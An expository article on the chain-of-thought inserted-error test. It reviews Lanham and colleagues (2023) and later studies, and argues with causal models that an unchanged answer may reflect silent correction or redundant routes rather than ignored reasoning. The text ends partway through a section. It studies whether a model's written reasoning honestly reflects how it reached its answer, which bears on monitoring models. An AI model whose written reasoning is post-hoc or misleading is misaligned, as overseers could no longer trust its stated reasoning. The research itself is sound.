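# Does ignoring an inserted reasoning error show unfaithfulness or robustness?

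## The inserted-error test and what its authors concluded

The inserted-error test checks whether the reasoning a large language model writes out before answering affects its answer. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An experimenter puts a mistake into one step of the reasoning, lets the model continue from there and checks whether the final answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed it as one of four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and other researchers have since used versions of it to score how far a model's written reasoning deserves trust. When the answer stays the same and is right, many researchers count the result against the model because it evidently did not use what it wrote. But the model may instead have recovered from the mistake, as most people would want it to, and the test result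 would be the same.

### Chains of thought, and how to tamper with one

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including the question, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes in this way before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and showed that a few worked examples in the prompt get a large enough model to write these steps. With eight examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reached the highest accuracy recorded at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

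Since the model works from whatever text stands in front of it, an experimenter can change that text. Take a shop that has 12 boxes of 7 pens and sells 30 pens. How many pens remain? A model might write:

- 12 × 7 = 84
- 84 − 30 = 54

The experimenter stops the text after the first line, replaces that line with "12 × 7 = 94", and has the model write the rest, which is called the continuation. Nothing marks the new line as an edit. If the model uses the written product, it subtracts 30 from 94 and answers 64. This is error propagation, and it clearly shows that the line about the boxes affected the answer.

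Following the written steps literally does not lead to 54, so if a model receives the 94 and still answers 54, something besides those steps contributed to its answer. We can't tell what that was from the answer alone.

### What faithfulness means

Researchers hope to measure faithfulness with such edits. Most of this literature uses the definition that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, under which an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its output. Lanham and colleagues adopted this definition for chains of thought.

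Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The two lines about the pens are entirely plausible, but rereading them can't show whether the model got to 54 by multiplying and then subtracting. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They also argued against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses something. A determined critic can therefore always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the process. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and for which inputs.

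The answer matters because some research assumes that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought and estimated that about 22% base a method or a safety argument on this assumption.

### The 2023 experiment

If reading the chain cannot settle whether it is faithful, researchers can alter it and see how the model responds. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected written reasoning to help. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought and split them into sentences, counting each sentence as a step.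 The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

The inserted-error test then went as follows.

1. The experimenters gave one sentence of the chain, along with the question, to another model and asked for a new version with at least one mistake in it. This second model had no assistant training, and three worked examples in the prompt showed it what to do.
2. They kept the original chain up to that sentence, put the mistaken version in its place and threw away everything after it.
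3. The first model wrote the rest of the chain afresh.
4. A separate prompt asked for the single most likely answer given all of the above, and the experimenters read off the probability of each option.

The experimenters estimated that the second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of the insertions may have failed.

One of their examples shows the test working as intended. The question says that 30% of a population own at least one TV and that 24% of those owners have four or more, then asks what share of the population has four or more. The model's original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was option D. The inserted error changed the 24% to 20%. The model then multiplied 20% by 30%, got 6%, found no such option and chose C, 4.67%. The authors describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67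 is. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have chosen D again, and the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the error.

In a companion test called early answering, the experimenters cut the chain off after the first sentence, after the second and so on, without inserting any mistakes, and each time asked for an immediate answer. They also asked with the whole chain removed. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences come too late to affect it. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after the conclusion was certain.

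Both tests yield a curve showing how often the answer matched the original one (vertical axis) against how much of the original chain came before the cut or the mistake (horizontal axis). The score is the area between this curve and the line at 100%. The experimenters computed it separately for chains of each length, then averaged the results, weighting each length by its share of the samples. If the answer stayed the same 90% of the time wherever the mistake fell, the score would be 0.10. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. The score does not depend on whether the original answer was correct.

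These are the scores, with the model's accuracy alongside.

| Task | What it asks | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text goes on | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
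| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | Easier grade-school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A mistake changed the answer roughly half the time on AQuA but only about one time in fourteen on ARC (Easy). This variation between tasks was the main finding, and Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model may rely on its written reasoning when it cannot do the task otherwise. The accuracy columns fit this explanation at both ends of the table, but the accuracy gain from reasoning does not predict the scores well. A chain of thought can evidently influence answers without making them more accurate. Reasoning added only about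 one point of accuracy on LogiQA, which has the second-highest scores. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet mistakes in it still changed many answers.

The remaining two tests were for hidden ways a chain might help. Replacing the chain with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the chain's benefit did not come from the extra computing time. A paraphrased chain worked about as well as the original, so the original wording probably did not contain hidden information that was useful to the model.

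These numbers describe one model from 2023 that wrote four sentences before answering. Today's reasoning models are a different sort of system, trained to write at length before they answer, so a score of 0.07 on easy science questions is not evidence about them. Researchers still use the method, and they still tend to interpret its results in a particular way.

### Bigger models, and a stand-in for the test

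The best-known claim from the 2023 work, that larger models reason less faithfully, comes from a simpler test than inserting errors. To save computing, Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes by how often the answer differs between a run with no written reasoning and a run with it, which is early answering with the entire chain removed. They justified the substitution by noting that this measure predicted the results of the full tests well, for instance the order of the eight tasks.

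On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them it also did so more often than the smaller models, probably because those could not yet use a chain of thought. The team then tried addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where they could set the difficulty. Answers with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and easier sums. The team concluded that only models of a certain capability on a task, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning.

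The proxy measures something rather narrow, though. A large model that gets 264 + 964 right without writing out its reasoning, and gets it right again when it does, counts as less faithful regardless of whether or how it used that reasoning. The measure also doesn't involve any mistake that a model could follow, ignore or correct.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and at first found similar curves. But weak models tend to choose the same letter whatever the options are, which alone can make their answers agree. To correct for this, they divided the rate of agreement by the rate at which a model keeps its letter when the options are shuffled. After that correction, the small models looked much less unfaithful and the score followed accuracy closely, with accuracy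 accounting for 74% of its variation, up from 2.5%. The larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful than the smaller ones. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a score so closely tied to accuracy measures faithfulness at all.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) also compares models of different sizes, and it does insert errors. Xin had 25 open models track four letters as they swapped places between boxes and write down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the error through to the answer 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time. At every size, models returned to the true arrangement at most 6% of the time. The size trend is the reverse of the one found in 2023, and the task explains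 much of the difference. Without written steps, even the models that could otherwise do the task did no better than chance with four or more swaps, so they had to rely on the text. Fourteen billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result does not show what the largest models would do, but it is evidence against a general rule that bigger models ignore their reasoning.

### From "not ignored" to "unfaithful"

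Lanham and colleagues make the modest claim that if inserting a mistake changes the final answer, "then the model is likely not ignoring the CoT" (chain of thought). In the pens example, an answer of 64 is good evidence that the model used the 94.

The claim that an *unchanged* answer shows the reasoning to be unfaithful is much stronger, and it does not follow. Even if every changed answer comes from a step the model used, the model may also use steps whose corruption leaves the answer unchanged. Getting from 54 to "unfaithful" requires the further premise that a model which uses its reasoning will follow an error in it. That premise does not hold for a model with any ability to check its work.

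The shift from one claim to the other starts in the 2023 paper itself. The note to its table of scores equates a higher score with greater faithfulness, and its abstract reports that larger models "produce less faithful reasoning" on most tasks, based on answers that did not change. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), largely the same group, go a little further in a companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They inserted mistakes into ordinary chains of thought and into chains that break a question into subquestions. The mistakes changed 9.6% of answers with ordinary chains, and 28.7% or 33.6% with subquestions, depending on whether the model answered the subquestions in one context or each in a fresh one. They stated the modest inference about changed answers, but they also described what the test detects as "unfaithful, ignored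 reasoning", which treats every unchanged answer as a case of the model ignoring its reasoning.

Later papers stated the stronger claim explicitly. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrated the test with a model that receives "1x2x3 = 8" in its reasoning and still answers 6. As they describe the test, ignoring the mistake shows that the model is unfaithful. They objected that this assumes the model needs the chain to answer correctly. If it doesn't, the test cannot distinguish a model that is faithful to its chain from one that is faithful to the question. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, expected a faithful model to change its decision after an inserted mistake, and dismissed the possibility of a correction as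 "exceedingly rare". In their results, Self-Refine, a method in which the model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its output, scored well on inserted mistakes but poorly on the tasks themselves. They attributed both results to its being more likely to change its answer. The test therefore measures something besides faithfulness, since a model can score well by being unstable.

By 2026 the stronger reading had become a scoring rule. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, summarized the inserted-error test with the sentence "Faithful reasoning should be affected by errors." The same summary gets the 2023 size trend backwards. Mehta's own measurements instead compared answers with and without reasoning on 100 math problems, scoring each problem 1 if reasoning changed the model's answer and 0, for unfaithful, if it did not. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.44 while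 solving 98% of the problems, so nearly all of its "unfaithful" cases must be problems it got right both with and without reasoning. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies a similar rule to edited explanations. The experimenters rewrite a model's explanation to support a different answer and return it to the model. The explanation counts as faithful only if the model switches to that answer, so resisting a bad argument is unfaithful by definition. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) makes a finer distinction by also considering the continuation, classifying a "self-correction" as faithful and a "silent-correction" as unfaithful.

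Barez and colleagues also list silent error correction as a form of unfaithfulness, and cite the 2023 experiment as evidence that it happens. The experiment does not establish this, because its score counts answers that stayed the same without separating errors the model corrected from errors it never used. The test also can't settle whether silent correction should count as unfaithful, since that is a dispute about what the word should cover.

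The stronger reading has practical consequences once it enters training. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, penalized a model for keeping its answer after a corrupted step. An editing program alters the chain, typically by swapping an operator such as plus for minus, and the model then minimizes

L_total = L_task − λ · D_KL(p_orig ‖ p_cf)

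Here L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and p_orig and p_cf are the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers after the original and the corrupted chain. D_KL measures how far apart those two sets of probabilities are, λ sets how much that distance matters, and the minus sign means that training pushes them apart. On GSM8K, corrupting a step changed the answer to 22% of correctly answered questions with standard training and 85% with the new training, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. In one example, a model with standard training keeps the answer 12 when "20 − 8" becomes "20 + 8", and the specially trained model switches to 28. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the model depends on its chain, and the results do support dependence. But the same penalty applies to a model that kept the 12 because it compensated for the bad operator,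 so in the pens example it would amount to training a model to answer 64.

Lanham and colleagues themselves listed reasons for caution. They wrote that they could not know whether a chain of thought matches the model's real reasoning process, because they had no independent way to observe that process. They also did not know whether their list of hypotheses was complete. They meant each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and none to be conclusive by itself. They also stated that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. For example, a model might multiply 12 by 7 and subtract 30 internally before writing anything, and then write those two steps down. Tampering with the text would not change the answer, because the text had no influence on it, but the text would still accurately describe how the model got there.

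*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), a later study, interprets its results more carefully. The experimenters alter the model's parameters to make it forget a reasoning step, instead of altering the text. When the answer stays the same, they allow that the intervention may have missed its target, that the model may have had several valid reasoning paths, or that the explanation may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat the rate of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness and draw no conclusion from the unchanged ones.

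The same caution applies to the unchanged 54, which has at least three possible explanations. The line about the boxes may have been a decorative step, with no causal part in producing the answer. The model may have made a silent correction, detecting or compensating for the 94 without mentioning it in the text. Or the model may have had redundant routes to 54, with two or more processes already running that could each produce the answer alone.

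## Three explanations of an unchanged answer

Under all three explanations, the model still answers 54 after 94 is inserted. They differ on what the written step does in an ordinary run, where nobody edits the text and the model writes 84 and answers 54. People who read a model's reasoning need to know this because they nearly always read ordinary runs. A small causal model of each explanation makes the difference exact.

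### A causal model for each explanation

A causal model of this kind consists of variables and equations, and each equation sets the value of one variable from the values of others. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, points out that these equations have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. They describe what value the variable on the left would take if the variables on the right had other values.

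Let Q be the question, S the written step and A the final answer. The model normally derives S from Q and writes 84, but the experimenter replaces this with 94. A can then come from two computations. Follow(S) is the answer that follows from the written step, which is 54 if the step has 84 and 64 if it has 94. Direct(Q) is the answer the model works out from the question without using the step, which is 54 either way.

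| Explanation | Equation for A | Role of S in the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative step | A = Direct(Q) | S did not cause the answer |
| Silent correction | A = Follow(S), unless a check finds S wrong; then A = Direct(Q) | S caused the answer |
| Redundant routes | Both computations run, and A = 54 if either gives 54 | S was one of two sufficient causes |

With S = 94, these equations all give 54 if the check in the silent-correction model catches the error. If the check misses it, the answer is 64. Explicit and silent correction have the same equation, so they differ only in what the model writes.

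After the edit, one computation gives 64 and the other gives 54, and the model has to settle on one of them. The equation for redundant routes assumes that the model answers 54. But a model could instead follow the edited text and answer 64, even though it had already worked out 54.

### The same rate from different mixtures

Experimenters test many questions and report how often the answer stayed the same. Let d, c and m be the shares of cases with a decorative step, with a step that the model uses subject to a check, and with redundant routes, so that d + c + m = 1. Let k be the chance that the check catches an error. Then

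unchanged rate = d + ck + m

A model that uses its steps and never checks them also fits, with k = 0. Suppose 80% of answers stay the same. Every row in this table gives that result, using invented numbers.

| d | c | k | m | Unchanged rate | Ordinary runs in which the step caused the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 50%, and another 20% as one of two sufficient causes |

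So the same score could come from a model that ignores most of what it writes or from one that uses every step and catches four errors in five. Testing more questions would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it would not show which row describes the model.

Since the shares add up to 1, the rate of *changed* answers is c(1 − k). It can't exceed c, so under these equations it is a lower bound on how often the model uses the step. This is why the study that made models forget reasoning steps could treat changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness. If 80% of answers are unchanged, c can be anything from 0.2 to 1. If we also knew that k was 0.6, we could calculate that c = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, but we still wouldn't know how the other half divides between decorative steps and redundant routes.

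The test is therefore far more informative when answers change. Xin's 14-billion-parameter models followed errors in the box-tracking task 97–100% of the time, so c must be at least 0.97 there. On ARC (Easy), where errors changed about 7% of answers, c could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.

### Causes that an experimenter can remove without effect

The inserted-error test checks whether an effect would have happened without its cause. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades because one of the main theories of causation rests on the same question. David Lewis gave that theory its best-known form in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that an event e causally depends on an event c when e would occur if c occurred and would not occur if c did not. When both events actually happened, only the second condition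 needs checking.

Lewis held that such counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Likewise, a changed answer in the test is enough to show that the reasoning influenced it, but the reasoning can be a cause even if the answer stays the same, because a backup cause may produce that answer when the reasoning is altered.

In Hitchcock's example, a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses their nerve. The trainee's shot caused the death, but the victim would have died without it. Philosophers call this preemption, since the shot forestalled a process that would have had the same result. Silent correction has the same structure. Normally, the model uses the written 84 to produce the answer and doesn't need to repair anything. When the experimenter corrupts the 84, the model silently corrects the error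 and reaches the same answer, which hides the step's usual role.

Redundant routes correspond to overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and each is enough to produce the effect. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Either dose alone would have killed him. Anyone who tested the doses by removing one at a time would find that neither made a difference, and would have to conclude that nobody poisoned Bob.

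Hitchcock handles preemption by asking what would have happened if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had *still* not fired. The victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot was a cause. Halpern built a similar idea into a formal definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). To test whether something was a cause, we may change it while holding other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) illustrates the definition with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's never hits the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

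Applied to the three models, this definition gives three different verdicts on the written 84:

- **Silent correction:** the repair did not run in the ordinary run. Keep it off, change 84 to 94, and the answer becomes 64. The 84 was a cause.
- **Redundant routes:** the direct computation did run. Keep it running, and changing the 84 has no effect. The answer changes only if both computations go wrong, so they are a cause jointly, and the 84 is part of that cause.
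- **Decorative step:** spoiling the direct computation is enough to change the answer whatever the text contains, so the 84 is not even part of a cause.

The models can therefore be told apart in principle, but the inserted-error test does not do so, because it changes the step and lets everything else change in response.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same difficulty, because they often disable one component at a time and look for a change in the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum activation. Disabling either one barely matters while the other is active, so a search through single neurons may miss both. Finding them requires intervening on combinations of neurons, and there are far too many combinations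 to try them all.

Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, disabling single components would reveal the active cause and miss only its backup. That seems too optimistic, because if the backup compensates fully, as in the rock-throwing case, disabling the active cause doesn't change the output, and the active cause goes unnoticed too. The inserted-error test has the same problem whenever the model fully repairs the error.

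Mueller also gives a reason to doubt that strict overdetermination is common. Researchers had found preemption in language models, but as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated groups of components whose effect is the same whether some or all of them are active. The effects of several components usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. A model could still have redundant routes to an answer. Two routes might each raise the probability of 54, and either alone might be enough to make it the most probable answer. An experimenter who records only the answer would then see no change after removing either one.

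### The boulder and the hiker

In a silent correction, the error sets off the repair, but the answer does not depend on the error. An example from the philosopher Ned Hall, which Mueller retells, shows how this can happen. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, and lived because of ducking, but would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

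The inserted 94 corresponds to the boulder, the repair to the hiker's ducking, and the correct answer to the hiker's survival. The repair depends on the error, and the answer 54 depends on the repair, because without it the model would have answered 64. But the answer does not depend on the error, because without the error it would also have been 54. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. It can hold at each link of a chain without holding between the first event and the last. It fails here because the boulder has two effects on the hiker's chances that cancel out. It could hit the hiker, but it also makes the hiker duck. Likewise, the 94 would lead to 64, but it also prompts the repair that prevents that answer.

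Philosophers disagree about whether the boulder caused the survival. Hitchcock denies it. Lewis, who wanted causation to be transitive, insisted that it did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The dispute does not affect the test, which measures dependence, because on any account the survival does not depend on the boulder. A model may therefore have responded strongly to an error that left its answer unchanged. Evidence of that response has to come from between the error and the answer, such as from the continuation or the model's internal values.

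### Causal structures in real models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tried to infer the causal structure linking three variables in actual models: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. The instruction covers the task description and its wording, while the question stays constant.

They tested whether the reasoning affects the answer by replacing the numbers in the model's chain of thought with random ones or, for logic problems, negating the last third of its statements. Where a dataset included perfect reasoning, they also substituted that. They tested whether the instruction affects the answer by rewording it (asking the model to act as a chef or a detective, for example) or adding a hint towards a wrong answer. They counted an effect as real if the change in accuracy was statistically significant. They tested four models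 on six tasks, for 24 model-task pairs.

| Structure | Reasoning affects answer | Instruction affects answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

Bao and colleagues regard the causal chain as ideal because the answer then comes from the reasoning alone. They take a common cause as a sign that the model is explaining an answer it already has. In ten of the 24 pairs, they found no effect of the reasoning on the answer. For six of those ten, the dataset had no perfect reasoning to substitute, so their conclusion is based only on the finding that damaged reasoning did not significantly lower accuracy. The same result could occur if the model silently corrected the damage or had redundant routes to the answer.

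GPT-4 solved 50% of the GSM8K word problems when it answered directly and 95% when it reasoned first. It still solved 93% when its reasoning contained random numbers, while the same change cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 74% to 2%. Bao and colleagues nevertheless classed GPT-4 as a causal chain on this task, because perfect reasoning raised its accuracy to 100%.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used only interventions meant to do harm. The figures for damaged reasoning were the same as in 2024, but without the test of perfect reasoning, GPT-4 moved from causal chain to isolation. Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as memorizing answers, so the unchanged answers that had counted as ideal reasoning in 2024 now counted as memorization.

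Memorization doesn't explain the result well, because a model that had memorized the answers should have got more than half of them right when it answered directly. Purely decorative reasoning doesn't fit either, since GPT-4 did over 40 points better with the damaged reasoning than with none. GPT-4 may have repaired the reasoning, using the words around the random numbers to tell which operations to perform and taking the correct numbers from the question. Bao and colleagues saw models recover in this way from other edits, such as reordered steps or mixed-up names. They dropped those edits because the models typically started a new line of reasoning.

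Fu and colleagues also tested reasoning models. They found the causal chain in 63% of model–task pairs, compared with 30% for ordinary models. The figure was 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were both trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is evidence that the written steps of these models affect their answers. But the causal chain label requires only a statistically significant effect, which may be small. Randomizing DeepSeek-R1's steps on a set of competition math problems lowered its accuracy only from 96% to 86%.

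The unchanged answers may have come from a part of the reasoning that was left intact. DeepSeek-R1 first writes a long stretch of thinking and then a tidier set of steps. Fu and colleagues randomized only one of these at a time, so when they randomized the steps, the model could have taken the answer from the thinking.

### Where the division blurs

The three explanations are idealizations, and the distinction between silent correction and redundant routes is especially unclear. Correcting an error requires a second route to the answer. The definitions separate the two explanations by whether that route was already running before the error appeared, but checking for an error may itself require running it. To detect that 12 × 7 is not 94, a model more or less has to compute 84, which is the first half of the direct computation. A model that checks every step therefore does some redundant work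 in every ordinary run. The output may never show whether the final answer depends on the written 84, the checked 84, or both.

The second route also doesn't have to start from the question. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps, while leaving the rest of the chain intact, revealed little about which steps were important. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because the model can still recover the correct answer from other steps.

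All three explanations can also apply within a single run. A model might have 12 × 7 memorized while also reading the 84 from its text, rely on the text for the subtraction but check it, and then add a closing sentence that has no effect. It is therefore safer to apply the shares d, c and m to individual steps than to whole chains of thought.

Text that a model does not need can still mislead it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the whole chain with ellipses changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Substituting an incorrect chain changed answers more often. On the Anachronisms task, where written reasoning improved accuracy least, the incorrect chain changed more than half of every model's answers.

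This weakens the lower bound derived above. If the text determines the answer with probability r when redundant routes conflict, the rate of changed answers becomes c(1 − k) + mr, and that rate alone no longer limits c. A model's answer might even depend on its text only when the text conflicts with the direct computation. A changed answer would then show that the step *can* affect the answer, but not that it did so in the ordinary run.

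Finally, a step can contribute a little to the answer. Dyrkolbotn varies the poisoning so that Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death unless Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. She is a cause under the two earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl. Lewis thought that we have no clear judgement about cases of symmetrical overdetermination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct computation alone gives 54 a probability of 90%, and that the written 84 raises this to 99%. The step contributed something, but the answer would have been the same without it. Whether to call the step decorative or redundant depends on which definition of a cause is used.

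## Could the model have answered without the written step?

If a model gives the right answer despite a corrupted step, it got that answer from somewhere else, and the most obvious source is the question, which it can still read. Researchers can check this with a question-only control, which compares the model's accuracy with and without a written chain of thought. If the chain barely improves accuracy, a right answer despite an error is weak evidence about whether the model uses the chain.

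### A condition for interpreting the test

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, turned this control into a formal requirement. Write acc for accuracy with the chain and acc_∅ for question-only accuracy. Under Garcia's rule, an experiment with corrupted steps is informative about the chain only if

acc − acc_∅ > ε_min

Here ε_min is the smallest gap that the researcher considers meaningful. A statistical test must also reject the hypothesis that the two accuracies are equal. Garcia requires both conditions to hold before asking whether corrupting a particular part of the chain lowers accuracy.

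ARC (Easy) fails this condition in the 2023 experiment, since the model scored 96% with and without reasoning. But equal accuracies don't always mean the model got the same questions right. If it answers a share p correctly without reasoning and a share q with it, it must get at least p + q − 1 right both ways. For ARC (Easy), that is 92% of the questions. For LogiQA, with 42% and 43%, the bound is below zero, so the two sets of correct answers might not overlap at all. On harder tasks, researchers need to compare the answers question by question.

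Inserted errors changed about 31% of the answers on LogiQA, so the chain can matter even when the control fails. A failed control only affects what we can conclude from the answers that stayed the same.

Passing the control doesn't show that the model needs any particular step, because the control removes the whole chain. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. It answered 97% of 100 questions correctly with a solution and 6% without, so it could have answered very few of them from the question alone. Yet accuracy was 98% when Garcia corrupted the steps in the first third of each solution, and 97% when the corrupted steps were in the middle third. The model must have got its answers from the rest of the text, which included a last line stating the answer.

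### How to stop a model from reasoning

Question-only accuracy is hard to measure because models often reason in writing even when the prompt asks for just the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They then tested 29 open models in two ways. In one, they asked for only the final answer. In the other, they forced a direct answer by writing its opening themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 tokens.

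On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens. These long answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and answers with a full chain of thought 46.9%. The requested answers were meant as a control without reasoning, but the long ones showed much of the benefit of reasoning.

The choice between requesting and forcing an answer can decide whether a model passes Garcia's condition. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. A chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 compared with forced ones. With a threshold of five points, it would fail one version of the control and pass the other. The forced version is the better match for question-only accuracy, though it can understate what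 a model can answer if the imposed format interferes with its output. The control is also becoming harder to run on the most capable systems because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

### What models can do without a chain

Written reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by about 61 points on the word problems in GSM8K but only 3 on the exam questions in MMLU. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 23% to 91% on GSM8K, and from 74% to 79% on MMLU. Exam questions often require recalling a fact, whereas a word problem requires several calculations in sequence.

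There is a theoretical reason why sequence matters. To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can only do a limited number of operations one after another. Writing a token and reading it back lets it continue from where it stopped. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that if an experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, and asks for an immediate answer, then

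accuracy without the chain's content ≤ ceiling

so the loss is at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling. For some tasks, such as multiplying out a long sequence of permutations, the ceiling is no better than guessing. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't forbid a model from solving a two-step problem about pens in one pass. But the practical losses are large as well. Erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 points on MATH-500 and AIME, a US mathematics competition.

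These results make it unlikely that the written reasoning of such models is entirely unnecessary for their answers on hard mathematics. They are weaker evidence about the inserted-error test, because that test usually lets the model keep writing. Low question-only accuracy rules out an immediate answer from the question, but the model might still notice the bad step, or recalculate the value, and reach the right answer in the continuation.

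### A difficulty gradient

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect the effects of errors with task difficulty. Jia and Mu started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operator. On the other datasets they used verbal errors, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or reversing a conclusion.

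Jia and Mu sorted the continuations into three groups. In silent bypass, the model continues with correct reasoning and doesn't mention the error. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer. The boundary between the first two groups depends heavily on the instructions given to the labelling model, so they base their main claims on error propagation. Silent bypass also has several possible explanations. The model may never have used the written step, may have corrected the error without saying so, or may have had another way to reach the answer.

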